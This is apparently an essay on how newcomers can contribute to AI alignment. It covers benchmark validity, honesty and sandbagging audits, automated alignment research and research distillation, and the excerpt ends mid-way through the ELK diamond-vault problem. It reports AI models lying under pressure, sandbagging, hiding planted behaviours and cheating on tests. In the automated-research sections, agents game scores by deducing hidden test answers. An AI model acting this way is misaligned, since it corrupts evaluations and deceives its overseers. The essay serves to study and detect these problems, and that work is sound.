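A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the order of those molecules. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has tested such predictions every two years since 1994. As Mohammed AlQuraishi explains in his journal letter *AlphaFold at CASP13*, the organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers.

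DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and placed first in the category for proteins with new kinds of fold. AlQuraishi, another entrant, wrote in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind had finished comfortably ahead of the second-placed group. DeepMind's team later reported highly accurate structures for 24 of the 43 protein sections in this category, against 14 for the next best method. In 2020 a new version of AlphaFold predicted structures to within the width of an atom, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

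Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 "What just happened?"* (2018) quotes AlQuraishi's complaint that the big drug companies had let "a complete outsider to the field" beat them. "Outsider" describes DeepMind as a company better than it describes the team. DeepMind had some of the world's best machine-learning engineers and a lot of computing power. John Jumper, who joined the project before the contest, had worked on protein simulation for years, and David Jones, a CASP veteran at University College London, advised the team. The team could also use decades of published protein structures and other people's methods. In Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the computational biologist Jinbo Xu said that DeepMind's 2018 approach was broadly similar to that of other teams using AI.

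The protein-folding contest CASP supplied fresh proteins, a deadline and judges with no stake in the result. If DeepMind had tested its program on published structures instead, biologists would have had reason to suspect that the answers were in its training data. A shared task like CASP can show that outsiders are skilled, but they have to develop that skill elsewhere. Amateurs could enter CASP too. Susume recalls in *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition* that players of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, entered in 2012 and 2014. They did not come to lead the field.

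### Why honesty is harder to score

CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, scores predictions against structures that laboratories have measured. Alignment researchers often want to know how a model would behave in a situation they can't set up, such as whether it would tell the truth if it believed that nobody could check, or about work too complicated for people to follow. Scoring the model's answers requires someone who can check them, which changes the situation. A model may also notice signs of a test and behave better than usual.

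Benchmarks measure a proxy for the property researchers care about, and somebody has to argue that the two are closely related. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, became a popular proxy for honesty. But a model can score higher by learning more facts, whether or not it says what it believes.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure how common this problem was.

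1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They reduced these to one capability score per model, using the weighted sum of test results that best separated the models. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

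| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
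| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general capability closely. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so several safety benchmarks measured capability at least as well as the tests designed for it. A developer could train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

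The choice of formula alone can make a score for how well models report their uncertainty depend on their accuracy. Suppose one model is 60 per cent sure of each answer and gets 60 per cent right, while another is 90 per cent sure and gets 90 per cent right. Both report their uncertainty perfectly. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy gives both models zero, the best possible score, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.20.

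A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, since more capable models may make fewer harmful mistakes. But the correlation suggests that the problem the benchmark measures will shrink without much help from safety researchers, which is useful for a newcomer to know when choosing a topic. Capability confounds the results less when someone trains one model in two different ways, because both versions start with the same capability. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to such comparisons once a benchmark became popular, and gave cases where they had not.

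### What has answered safetywashing

Richard Ren went on to lead the design of a benchmark that scores honesty separately from knowledge, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write publicity for a client who would be embarrassed by the truth. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. If the model claims under pressure that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 per cent but, when asked neutrally, says it was 11.4 per cent, it has lied. A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

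Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases, 500 of which they kept private. Lying rates for ten of the best-known models ranged from 27 to 63 per cent. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so MASK did separate accuracy from honesty. However, an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. MASK also tests honesty only in situations that people have written and can check. Ren and colleagues avoided invented names like "ABC Company" partly because such details can make a prompt look like a test.

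Later studies tested whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks said to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether they used another language model as the judge than by whether they shared a subject.

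Desai and colleagues give an example of how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from BBQ, a widely used benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between tests isn't always a fault, since bias and safety may each be several different things. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites another study in which results on one safety benchmark hardly carried over to others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended that designers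 borrow more from measurement theory and risk management.

Five independent researchers found an even simpler fault in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. As Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out, 52.7 per cent of its 571 records are unsafe. Imagine a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are right, so its precision is 0.527. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the two:

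2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Statisticians already knew that F1 has this weakness, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic to check whether a particular benchmark has it.

An early result also misled the researchers. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A newcomer able to test only a few models could easily have reported this trade-off as a real finding.

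### Benchmarks for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers used to judge a new tool largely by whether its explanations looked convincing. In 2025, researchers introduced three benchmarks meant to replace this judgment with a score.

AxBench, from a group at Stanford, tests whether a method can detect a chosen concept inside a model and steer the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better than any method that altered their internal activity. Sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler techniques at both detection and steering. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures, and its creators used it to compare more than 200 of them. Autoencoders that scored better on the quick measures developers usually relied on often did no better on the more practical ones.

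The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has one track for finding the circuit behind a task and another for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result. On the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. A student planning to spend a year on sparse autoencoders could learn this from the benchmark without knowing anyone at a laboratory.

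MIB's scores are less conclusive than CASP's because nobody knows the true circuit in most real models. The score for a proposed circuit mainly measures how well the model still performs when everything outside that circuit is disabled, and two quite different circuits might both do well. When the BlackboxNLP workshop made MIB its shared task in 2025, only three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track, although they improved on the existing methods.

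### Searching a model for a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. The organisers know the answer because they planted the flaw, as with the small flawed models that researchers use to study misalignment. In the first well-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that the model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its training.

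*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which would let a dangerous model look harmless. Three or four auditors at a time examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one model correctly, having missed one that was sandbagging and flagged all three that were not. The organisers then let them train the models as well, and after another 80 person-hours they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than expected from guessing.

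The auditors had trouble deciding which evidence to believe. Reading transcripts made innocent models look suspicious, while a tool that examined the models' internal activity correctly identified one sandbagging model but gave false alarms elsewhere. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved innocent models too. The game used too few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't give a reliable success rate for any method. Taylor and colleagues released the models, so newcomers can practise on them.

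Human auditing makes a poor benchmark because a team that has learned a model's hidden behaviour cannot repeat the same test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. Most of the researchers worked in fellowships for newer researchers, the Anthropic Fellows Program or MATS. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It did this 16 times for each model with each tool.

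| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up many prompts for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
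| Changes to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that looked inside the model helped with some behaviours, but none matched the best conversational tools overall. In one set of runs, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success at spotting a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. Two of the helper-model tools raised it to 15 in 16.

Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Average success was 51 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22 per cent on the hardest. Someone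 who developed a tool on the easy models alone would probably greatly overestimate how well it works.

AuditBench gives newcomers something close to a common task, with 56 known answers and a score that needs no human judge. The large models need considerable computing power, but the benchmark also includes a set of 14-billion-parameter models. Because Sheshadri and colleagues planted every flaw deliberately, a high score would not show that the same tool could find flaws that arose by accident.

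### Who enters, and what happens to them

Prizes could draw outsiders into this work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, tried this with SafeBench, which rewarded new benchmarks, whereas other organisations have offered prizes for written proposals. SafeBench received nearly a hundred submissions, and eight won a share of $250,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

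At least one prize went to experienced researchers. AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, won a $50,000 first prize. ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs developed it together and had already presented it at NeurIPS. The prize rewarded good work that existed anyway, and may have helped other people find it.

No one seems to have published a breakdown of SafeBench's entrants by experience, or followed them afterwards. The roughly 90 unsuccessful submissions would be the most informative, since they probably include more newcomers. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by an entrant, ndurner, reports that a later open contest to find safety faults in OpenAI's gpt-oss model attracted more than 600 submissions, and that fifteen teams eventually presented their work. Those figures show that many people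 will attempt a well-defined task when there is a prize, but not how many continued afterwards.

### AI agents on scored problems

A task that needs no senior reader suits an AI agent at least as well as it suits a newcomer. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem with a numerical score. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the people: it labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the lost performance that the larger model recovers:

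(student − weak teacher) / (student with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75 per cent of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 per cent of the time, then the students improve on the teacher by 15 and 20 points respectively, and the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task about which chat answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, sharing results and code with one another. Their 800 combined hours cost about $18,000. The agents improved faster when the researchers started each one in a different, loosely described direction.

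The agents also raised scores in ways unrelated to the problem. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On a coding version, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also deduced some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks, and when they fixed one loophole, the agents found others.

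The agents' best method for chat answers also worked on mathematics and code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the larger model's first guesses were too poor for the method to use. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out enough of the model's knowledge, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tended to depend on the data and models the agents had worked with.

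A follow-up in August 2026 guarded against some of these failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The score for each fault combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model noticeably less capable, and kept one further benchmark secret from the agents.

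The agents improved the score for all ten faults, closing between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score in the two cases reported here. The leading methods also improved results on every secret benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

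Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults the researchers worked on, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write down a method and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try around 150 methods and keep the best. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

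All of these faults already had benchmarks, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through a long period of further training. The results also provide little evidence about faults that no one has learned to measure. But an agent in the August study cost only about $4 an hour to run, so it now makes little sense for a newcomer to spend months raising a published score by hand, except as practice.

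Finding out what a benchmark score measures remains a good project for someone without a laboratory, as Youting Wang and colleagues showed with R-Judge. Desai and colleagues have made this work easier by releasing the answers and scores of all 53 models. A newcomer who wants to improve on existing honesty tests can run a new one on a few of the same models and see whether its results match those of other honesty tests or merely rank the models by how much they know.

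## Explaining existing research more clearly

A newcomer who wants to test a benchmark or patch a model first has to understand what other people have found, and much of that reading is harder than it needs to be. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Shan Carter compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. Researchers could make the climb easier by writing good tutorials, reviews and textbooks, but they mostly leave each newcomer to climb unaided. Olah and Carter call the wasted effort research debt.

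LessWrong, a forum where many alignment ideas first appear, quotes Olah and Carter's list of four kinds of research debt. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation. Undigested ideas are still in their rough original form, and nobody has yet found the right analogy or way of thinking about them. Bad notation persists when a field keeps its first symbols and definitions, as when physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. Noise is the many papers from which a reader must struggle to extract a sentence of content. Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly as noise.

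"Research Debt" argues that clearer explanations are worth the effort because an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to understand it. If an explanation takes a hours to write and b hours to read, the total time for N readers is a + bN hours, so with enough readers, almost any effort that reduces b saves time overall. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, and saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours.

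Alignment research has a small audience. If an explanation took 50 hours to write and reached 500 people, it would have to save each of them six minutes to make up for the writing time, which is easy for an idea that takes days to learn from the original papers. With only 20 readers, it would have to save each of them two and a half hours.

Olah and Carter thought researchers avoid explaining things mainly because most good researchers have more to gain from pursuing new results, though some also want their work to look difficult. Refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a less skilled writer can't easily take over. People who would enjoy this work have no career path, few places to learn and few examples to follow, because other researchers don't count an explanation as a real contribution.

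### One idea before and after

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing in the late 1990s, is a good example of what distillation can change. It deals with models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity, λ, measures the effective complexity of such a model.

The formal definition of λ starts from a function of a variable z:

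ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)ᶻ φ(w) dw

Here w is a setting of the model's parameters, K(w) measures how far the model is from the truth at that setting, and φ(w) is the probability given to the setting before seeing any data. The function becomes infinite at certain negative values of z, and the one closest to zero is −λ. Watanabe's proofs use a deep theorem from algebraic geometry. A reader could understand every symbol in this definition and still not know why λ is useful.

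Introductions for alignment researchers start with the simpler question of how many settings are almost as good as the best one. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is w². The error stays below a small threshold ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the error is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The exponent of ε is λ, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With a threshold of 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the model with the smaller λ has a range of nearly perfect settings ten times as wide.

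In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so 2λ can be read as the effective number of parameters. In a neural network, this number can be much lower than the actual parameter count. When two solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning gives more probability to the one with the smaller λ. This may be one reason very large networks do more than memorise their training examples.

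The two definitions agree. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the formal definition gives 1/(2z + 1) for an error of w², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. For an error of w⁴, it gives 1/(4z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/4. Watanabe also had the definition based on widths, and later explainers mainly put it first and added pictures and small examples.

The simplified version leaves out a logarithmic factor that the width also contains in certain models. More importantly, it leaves out that Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the error. A newcomer who knows only the simplified version could easily overstate what it shows.

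### What it cost to run Distill

Olah and Carter helped found the journal Distill, which ran from 2016 to 2021, to give explainers the academic credit they lacked. Its web articles often had diagrams that readers could adjust. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers, averaging 23 citations each, and had more than a million readers, according to Distill (2018). Some articles linked to notebooks in which readers could rerun and change the code behind a diagram. About 3 per cent of the readers of those articles, or more than 6,000 people, opened one. Nobody seems to have tracked whether any of them went on to do research.

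Few researchers had the design skills for such articles, so the editors taught them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. With roughly 80,000 readers per paper, saving each reader four seconds would make up for even 80 hours of editing. But the editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and saving readers time did not free up any of their own. They also fell behind on a prize for outstanding explanations, which had attracted 59 entries, some of them lecture series lasting many hours.

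Distill's editors stopped accepting new work in July 2021. Distill (2021) cites burnout and the conflict editors faced when they had to decide whether to reject an article after spending weeks helping its author. The editors had also stopped believing in their original plan, because they found that open-minded institutions took good explanations seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. They concluded that the real obstacle was the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill that each article required.

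In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) found no successor to the journal. She estimated that each article had needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert.

The journal Distill helped create mechanistic interpretability. In 2020 it began publishing *Circuits*, a series in which Olah and colleagues analysed the inner workings of an image-recognition network, and many later researchers built on it. But because *Circuits* presented new results, its success is evidence that writing up discoveries clearly is useful, and only weak evidence that explaining existing research again is.

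### Calls, contests and courses

The best-known appeal for explainers in alignment is John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* of April 2022, collected in LessWrong's *distillation and pedagogy*. Wentworth, who works on mathematical theories of agency, had needed about two months to turn one rough piece of mathematics into a readable post, and still didn't think the explanation was very good. He wanted some people to explain published work independently and others to work alongside a particular researcher. That August, *Another call for EA distillers* (JulianHazell, 2022) asked for a similar role in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work.

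Nine days after Wentworth's post, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest for university students. Entrants had to explain the most confusing part of an existing piece of alignment writing. The group received 48 submissions from 26 universities and gave 17 prizes worth $9,000 in total. Running and judging the contest took about 130 to 150 hours.

Several winners went on to do useful work. Adam Khoja, who came first with an explanation of one of Wentworth's own research programmes, later helped write *Safetywashing*. Gabriel Wu, who came second, worked on estimating how often a language model produces very rare outputs. Callum McDougall, one of six people who won $500, founded ARENA.

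These three were able students at Berkeley, Harvard and Cambridge who were interested enough to enter, so the contest may only have identified them early. Wentworth judged that the winner was already at about the right level for MATS. The organiser said the contest had introduced some students to the subject and helped her recommend promising people to mentors. No one seems to have published a follow-up of the other 31 entrants, or of the more than 100 people who registered interest but never entered.

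There is even less evidence about how the entries affected readers. The judges worked in alignment and scored them for clarity, depth and accessibility, but nobody tested whether a beginner understood the idea better after reading one. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful.

A wave of similar posts followed, and one forum member who had encouraged people to write them later found many of them disappointing. Good explanations take skill, and most of the writers were beginners explaining an idea in order to learn it. One of them needed two or three hours to understand a post by Wentworth and about three days to explain it, plus around two hours of Wentworth's time. Another researcher suspected that writing explanations had taught him more than they would ever teach anyone else. Readers can't easily tell which posts are good, and some may be useful only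 to the people who wrote them.

Introductory courses add a schedule and group discussion to the reading. The best known began in 2021, when small groups met each week with a facilitator to discuss a reading list by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course, reported in 2024 that about 37 per cent of its 2022 participants were working on AI safety, up from about 5 per cent when they started. Many of them had probably signed up because they already hoped to work in the field, which was hiring quickly in those two years. The figure also doesn't show how much of the increase came from clearer reading rather than from the discussions and contacts.

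Singular learning theory is the most encouraging case for writers, because two people who explained it went on to do research with it. Jesse Hoogland, a physicist by training, published a popular introduction in January 2023, and Liam Carroll followed with a longer series that summer. With the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others, they later used the theory's learning coefficient, λ, to identify stages in the training of small transformers. Hoogland and Murfet also helped found Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to alignment.

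However, Carroll had already written a master's thesis on the theory with Murfet before he explained it. Readers could also learn from a June 2023 workshop in Berkeley, which brought newcomers together with people who knew the theory, and from seminars that Murfet's group ran online. Nobody seems to have asked the people now working on the theory how they learned it, or tried to find out how many others read the introductions and gave up.

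### Feynman's diagrams

The history of physics offers a better test of whether a clear text is enough. Quantum electrodynamics describes how electric charges and light interact, and in the 1940s physicists found it extremely hard to calculate with. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and they can exchange any number. Each extra photon makes the contribution about 137 times smaller, so the first few contributions should give a good approximation. But even the first round of corrections ran to hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long, and many of the results were infinite.

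Richard Feynman drew each possibility as a picture, with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons.

1. The physicist chooses how many points in the picture, called vertices, will have a photon line meeting an electron line, and draws every distinct picture with that number.
2. They replace each line with a standard mathematical expression, and each vertex with another that contains the electron's charge.
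3. They add up the results over all the places where the particles could meet, and then add the pictures together.

One diagram with two vertices describes two electrons exchanging one photon, but describing an exchange of two photons takes nine diagrams with four vertices each. Feynman then used further tricks to remove the infinities. In Olah and Carter's terms, he had given an old theory better notation.

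Historian David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) recounts that leading physicists couldn't follow Feynman when he presented his diagrams in 1948. Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague who had spent months talking to him, then wrote the explanation. Dyson's articles gave step-by-step rules for using the diagrams, derived the rules from basic principles and showed a general way to remove infinities from the calculations. They appeared months before Feynman's own papers, and other physicists cited them more often. From 1949, readers of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had good written instructions for the method.

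Few people seem to have learned from the instructions alone. Dyson had also taught the method in person to other young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who soon took jobs at other universities and taught their own students. These researchers and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the *Physical Review* articles that used the diagrams between 1949 and 1954. All but two of the 114 people who wrote such articles had learned from someone in Dyson's network or dealt directly with Feynman.

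Readers without such a contact struggled to learn the method. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged increasingly detailed letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the Princeton group, told a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his thesis topic or leave, because nobody there could teach him the method.

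These counts have limitations. Kaiser could only count people who published, so he would have missed anyone who learned from Dyson's articles and used the diagrams only privately. People in the Princeton network also had better access to jobs, unpublished drafts and suitable problems, any of which could have helped them publish. In a small field, many physicists would have known somebody in the network whether or not they needed teaching.

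Comparing countries helps a little. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2016), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted epidemic models to the growing number of authors who used the diagrams. The diagrams spread especially fast in Japan, where physicists had already developed similar methods and had new institutions for sharing information. They arrived later in the Soviet Union and spread more slowly there, reaching a similar pace only after Soviet physicists started meeting Americans again in the mid-1950s. But the Cold War restricted more than teaching, and Bettencourt and colleagues also mention resistance from Soviet institutions.

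Kaiser, Ito and Hall (2004), in *Spreading the tools of theory*, concluded that people could learn something about Feynman diagrams from written instructions alone, but only rarely, slowly and with great difficulty. It had become easier by the mid-1950s, when textbooks had tables translating each part of a diagram into mathematics and physicists had spent several years finding out where students went wrong.

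Bettencourt and colleagues warn that other ideas may spread differently, because the diagrams are a tool for long calculations that takes practice to learn. Much of interpretability also takes practice. An experienced colleague can spot a mistake in an activation-patching experiment in a minute, when a newcomer might search for it all day. But the newcomer can run the code and compare the result with a known answer, which the three letter writers of 1950 could not do. Written explanations should therefore help newcomers more in interpretability than they did in physics, and less in the more mathematical agendas, where there may be nothing to run.

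### The case for reading the originals

Some researchers see the difficulty of original papers as part of the training. Readers who work through a paper have to find the assumptions, fill in missing steps and decide what to believe. A good explanation does much of this for them. For example, someone who had struggled with Watanabe's proofs, instead of reading the easy account of λ, would know that the proofs apply to Bayesian learning. Nanda discourages long spells of reading but still warns newcomers that many papers are misleading or false, and they can't learn to recognise these from summaries.

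Olah and Carter reply that struggling to understand existing research is nothing to be proud of. Much of the difficulty comes from poor writing rather than the idea itself. A reader can spend a day working out what a badly chosen symbol means without learning more about the idea. With a clear explanation, they could spend that day on an experiment and find out sooner whether they were right. The people who get the most from struggling with an idea may be those who then explain it, and they sometimes find mistakes in the original work.

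No one seems to have tested either view on people learning to do research. A sensible compromise is to rely on explanations for most of the field and read the originals closely for the few results a project depends on. Even a good explanation may take more than one reading. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained model could acquire goals of its own, brought together ideas that many alignment researchers already used. One of those researchers considers it among the field's most valuable distillations. A newcomer found every sentence hard to read at first, and much easier some months later.

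### AI tutors

A language model can write a new explanation for each reader, which changes Olah and Carter's calculation. Nobody has to spend 50 hours on an article before the first reader benefits, and an idea with only 20 interested readers can still get a clear explanation. The reader can also ask what a symbol means or ask for an easier example.

In September 2025 Nanda advised newcomers to use language models throughout their training. He told them to give the model the paper, or the source code of the library they were using, because it answers much better when it has the material. To learn a technique such as activation patching, he suggested they describe it in their own words, ask the model what they got wrong and repeat this until the description is right. Because models tend to flatter their users, he also suggested pretending that somebody else wrote the description and asking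 for help criticising it. He expected this advice to go out of date fast, and the models have improved a lot since.

In Nanda's method, the learner does the explaining, and the available trials suggest that this matters. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but in a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers had similar results.

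A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn more. In 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared one with a good interactive class for 194 physics undergraduates. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. But the lessons covered standard material, and the teaching staff had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow. Nobody has written such solutions for a three-month-old alignment result, so an explanation may contain errors that neither the model nor the learner catches.

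There seems to be no controlled study of people using AI tutors to learn research-level material. A programme like ARENA could run one without much difficulty. Half the participants would get a human-written explanation of a recent paper, and the rest would get the paper itself and a language model. A week later, everyone would try to reproduce the main result without help.

AI tutors can probably already do much of what the 2022 contest asked students to do, which was to make one difficult post easier to read. They can also help a reader deal with noise by summarising papers before the reader decides which to study. Bad notation and undigested ideas are harder to fix this way, because a private explanation doesn't help the next reader. Physicists could check one another's calculations because they had all learned roughly the same rules for drawing the diagrams. Twenty newcomers who each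 learn λ through a different analogy still need to agree on what it means before they can work together.

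## Agendas that are hard to break into starter problems

Clear explanations and shared code help newcomers most when researchers already agree on the question. In some alignment agendas, much of the work still consists of deciding how to state the problem. Newcomers may have no small experiment to run, and experts may disagree about whether a proposed answer addresses the problem.

### A diamond in a vault

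In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group then consisting of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for ideas on one such problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault.

An AI system runs the traps and sensors of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The owners choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. But many plans are too complicated for them to understand, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still look fine. To predict it correctly, the predictor must contain, somewhere, the information that something would block the camera.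 The problem of training the system to report such information honestly is known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

An obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, but two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. A "direct translator" would put the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a "human simulator" would output what a person watching the footage would believe.

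| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people can't supply reliable answers to train on. Human mistakes elsewhere in the training data would even favour the human simulator, because it copies them.

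ARC treats research on this problem as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely. Some participants found this standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk. But it lets theorists find out unusually quickly that an idea has failed.

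Sam Marks, one of the prizewinners, suggested penalising a reporter whose answer changes a lot when the world has changed only a little.

1. The builder imagines a thief who covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The thief takes one second to put up the screen on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera never catches it. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly says that the diamond is safe. The direct translator's answer hardly changes, so the penalty should favour it.
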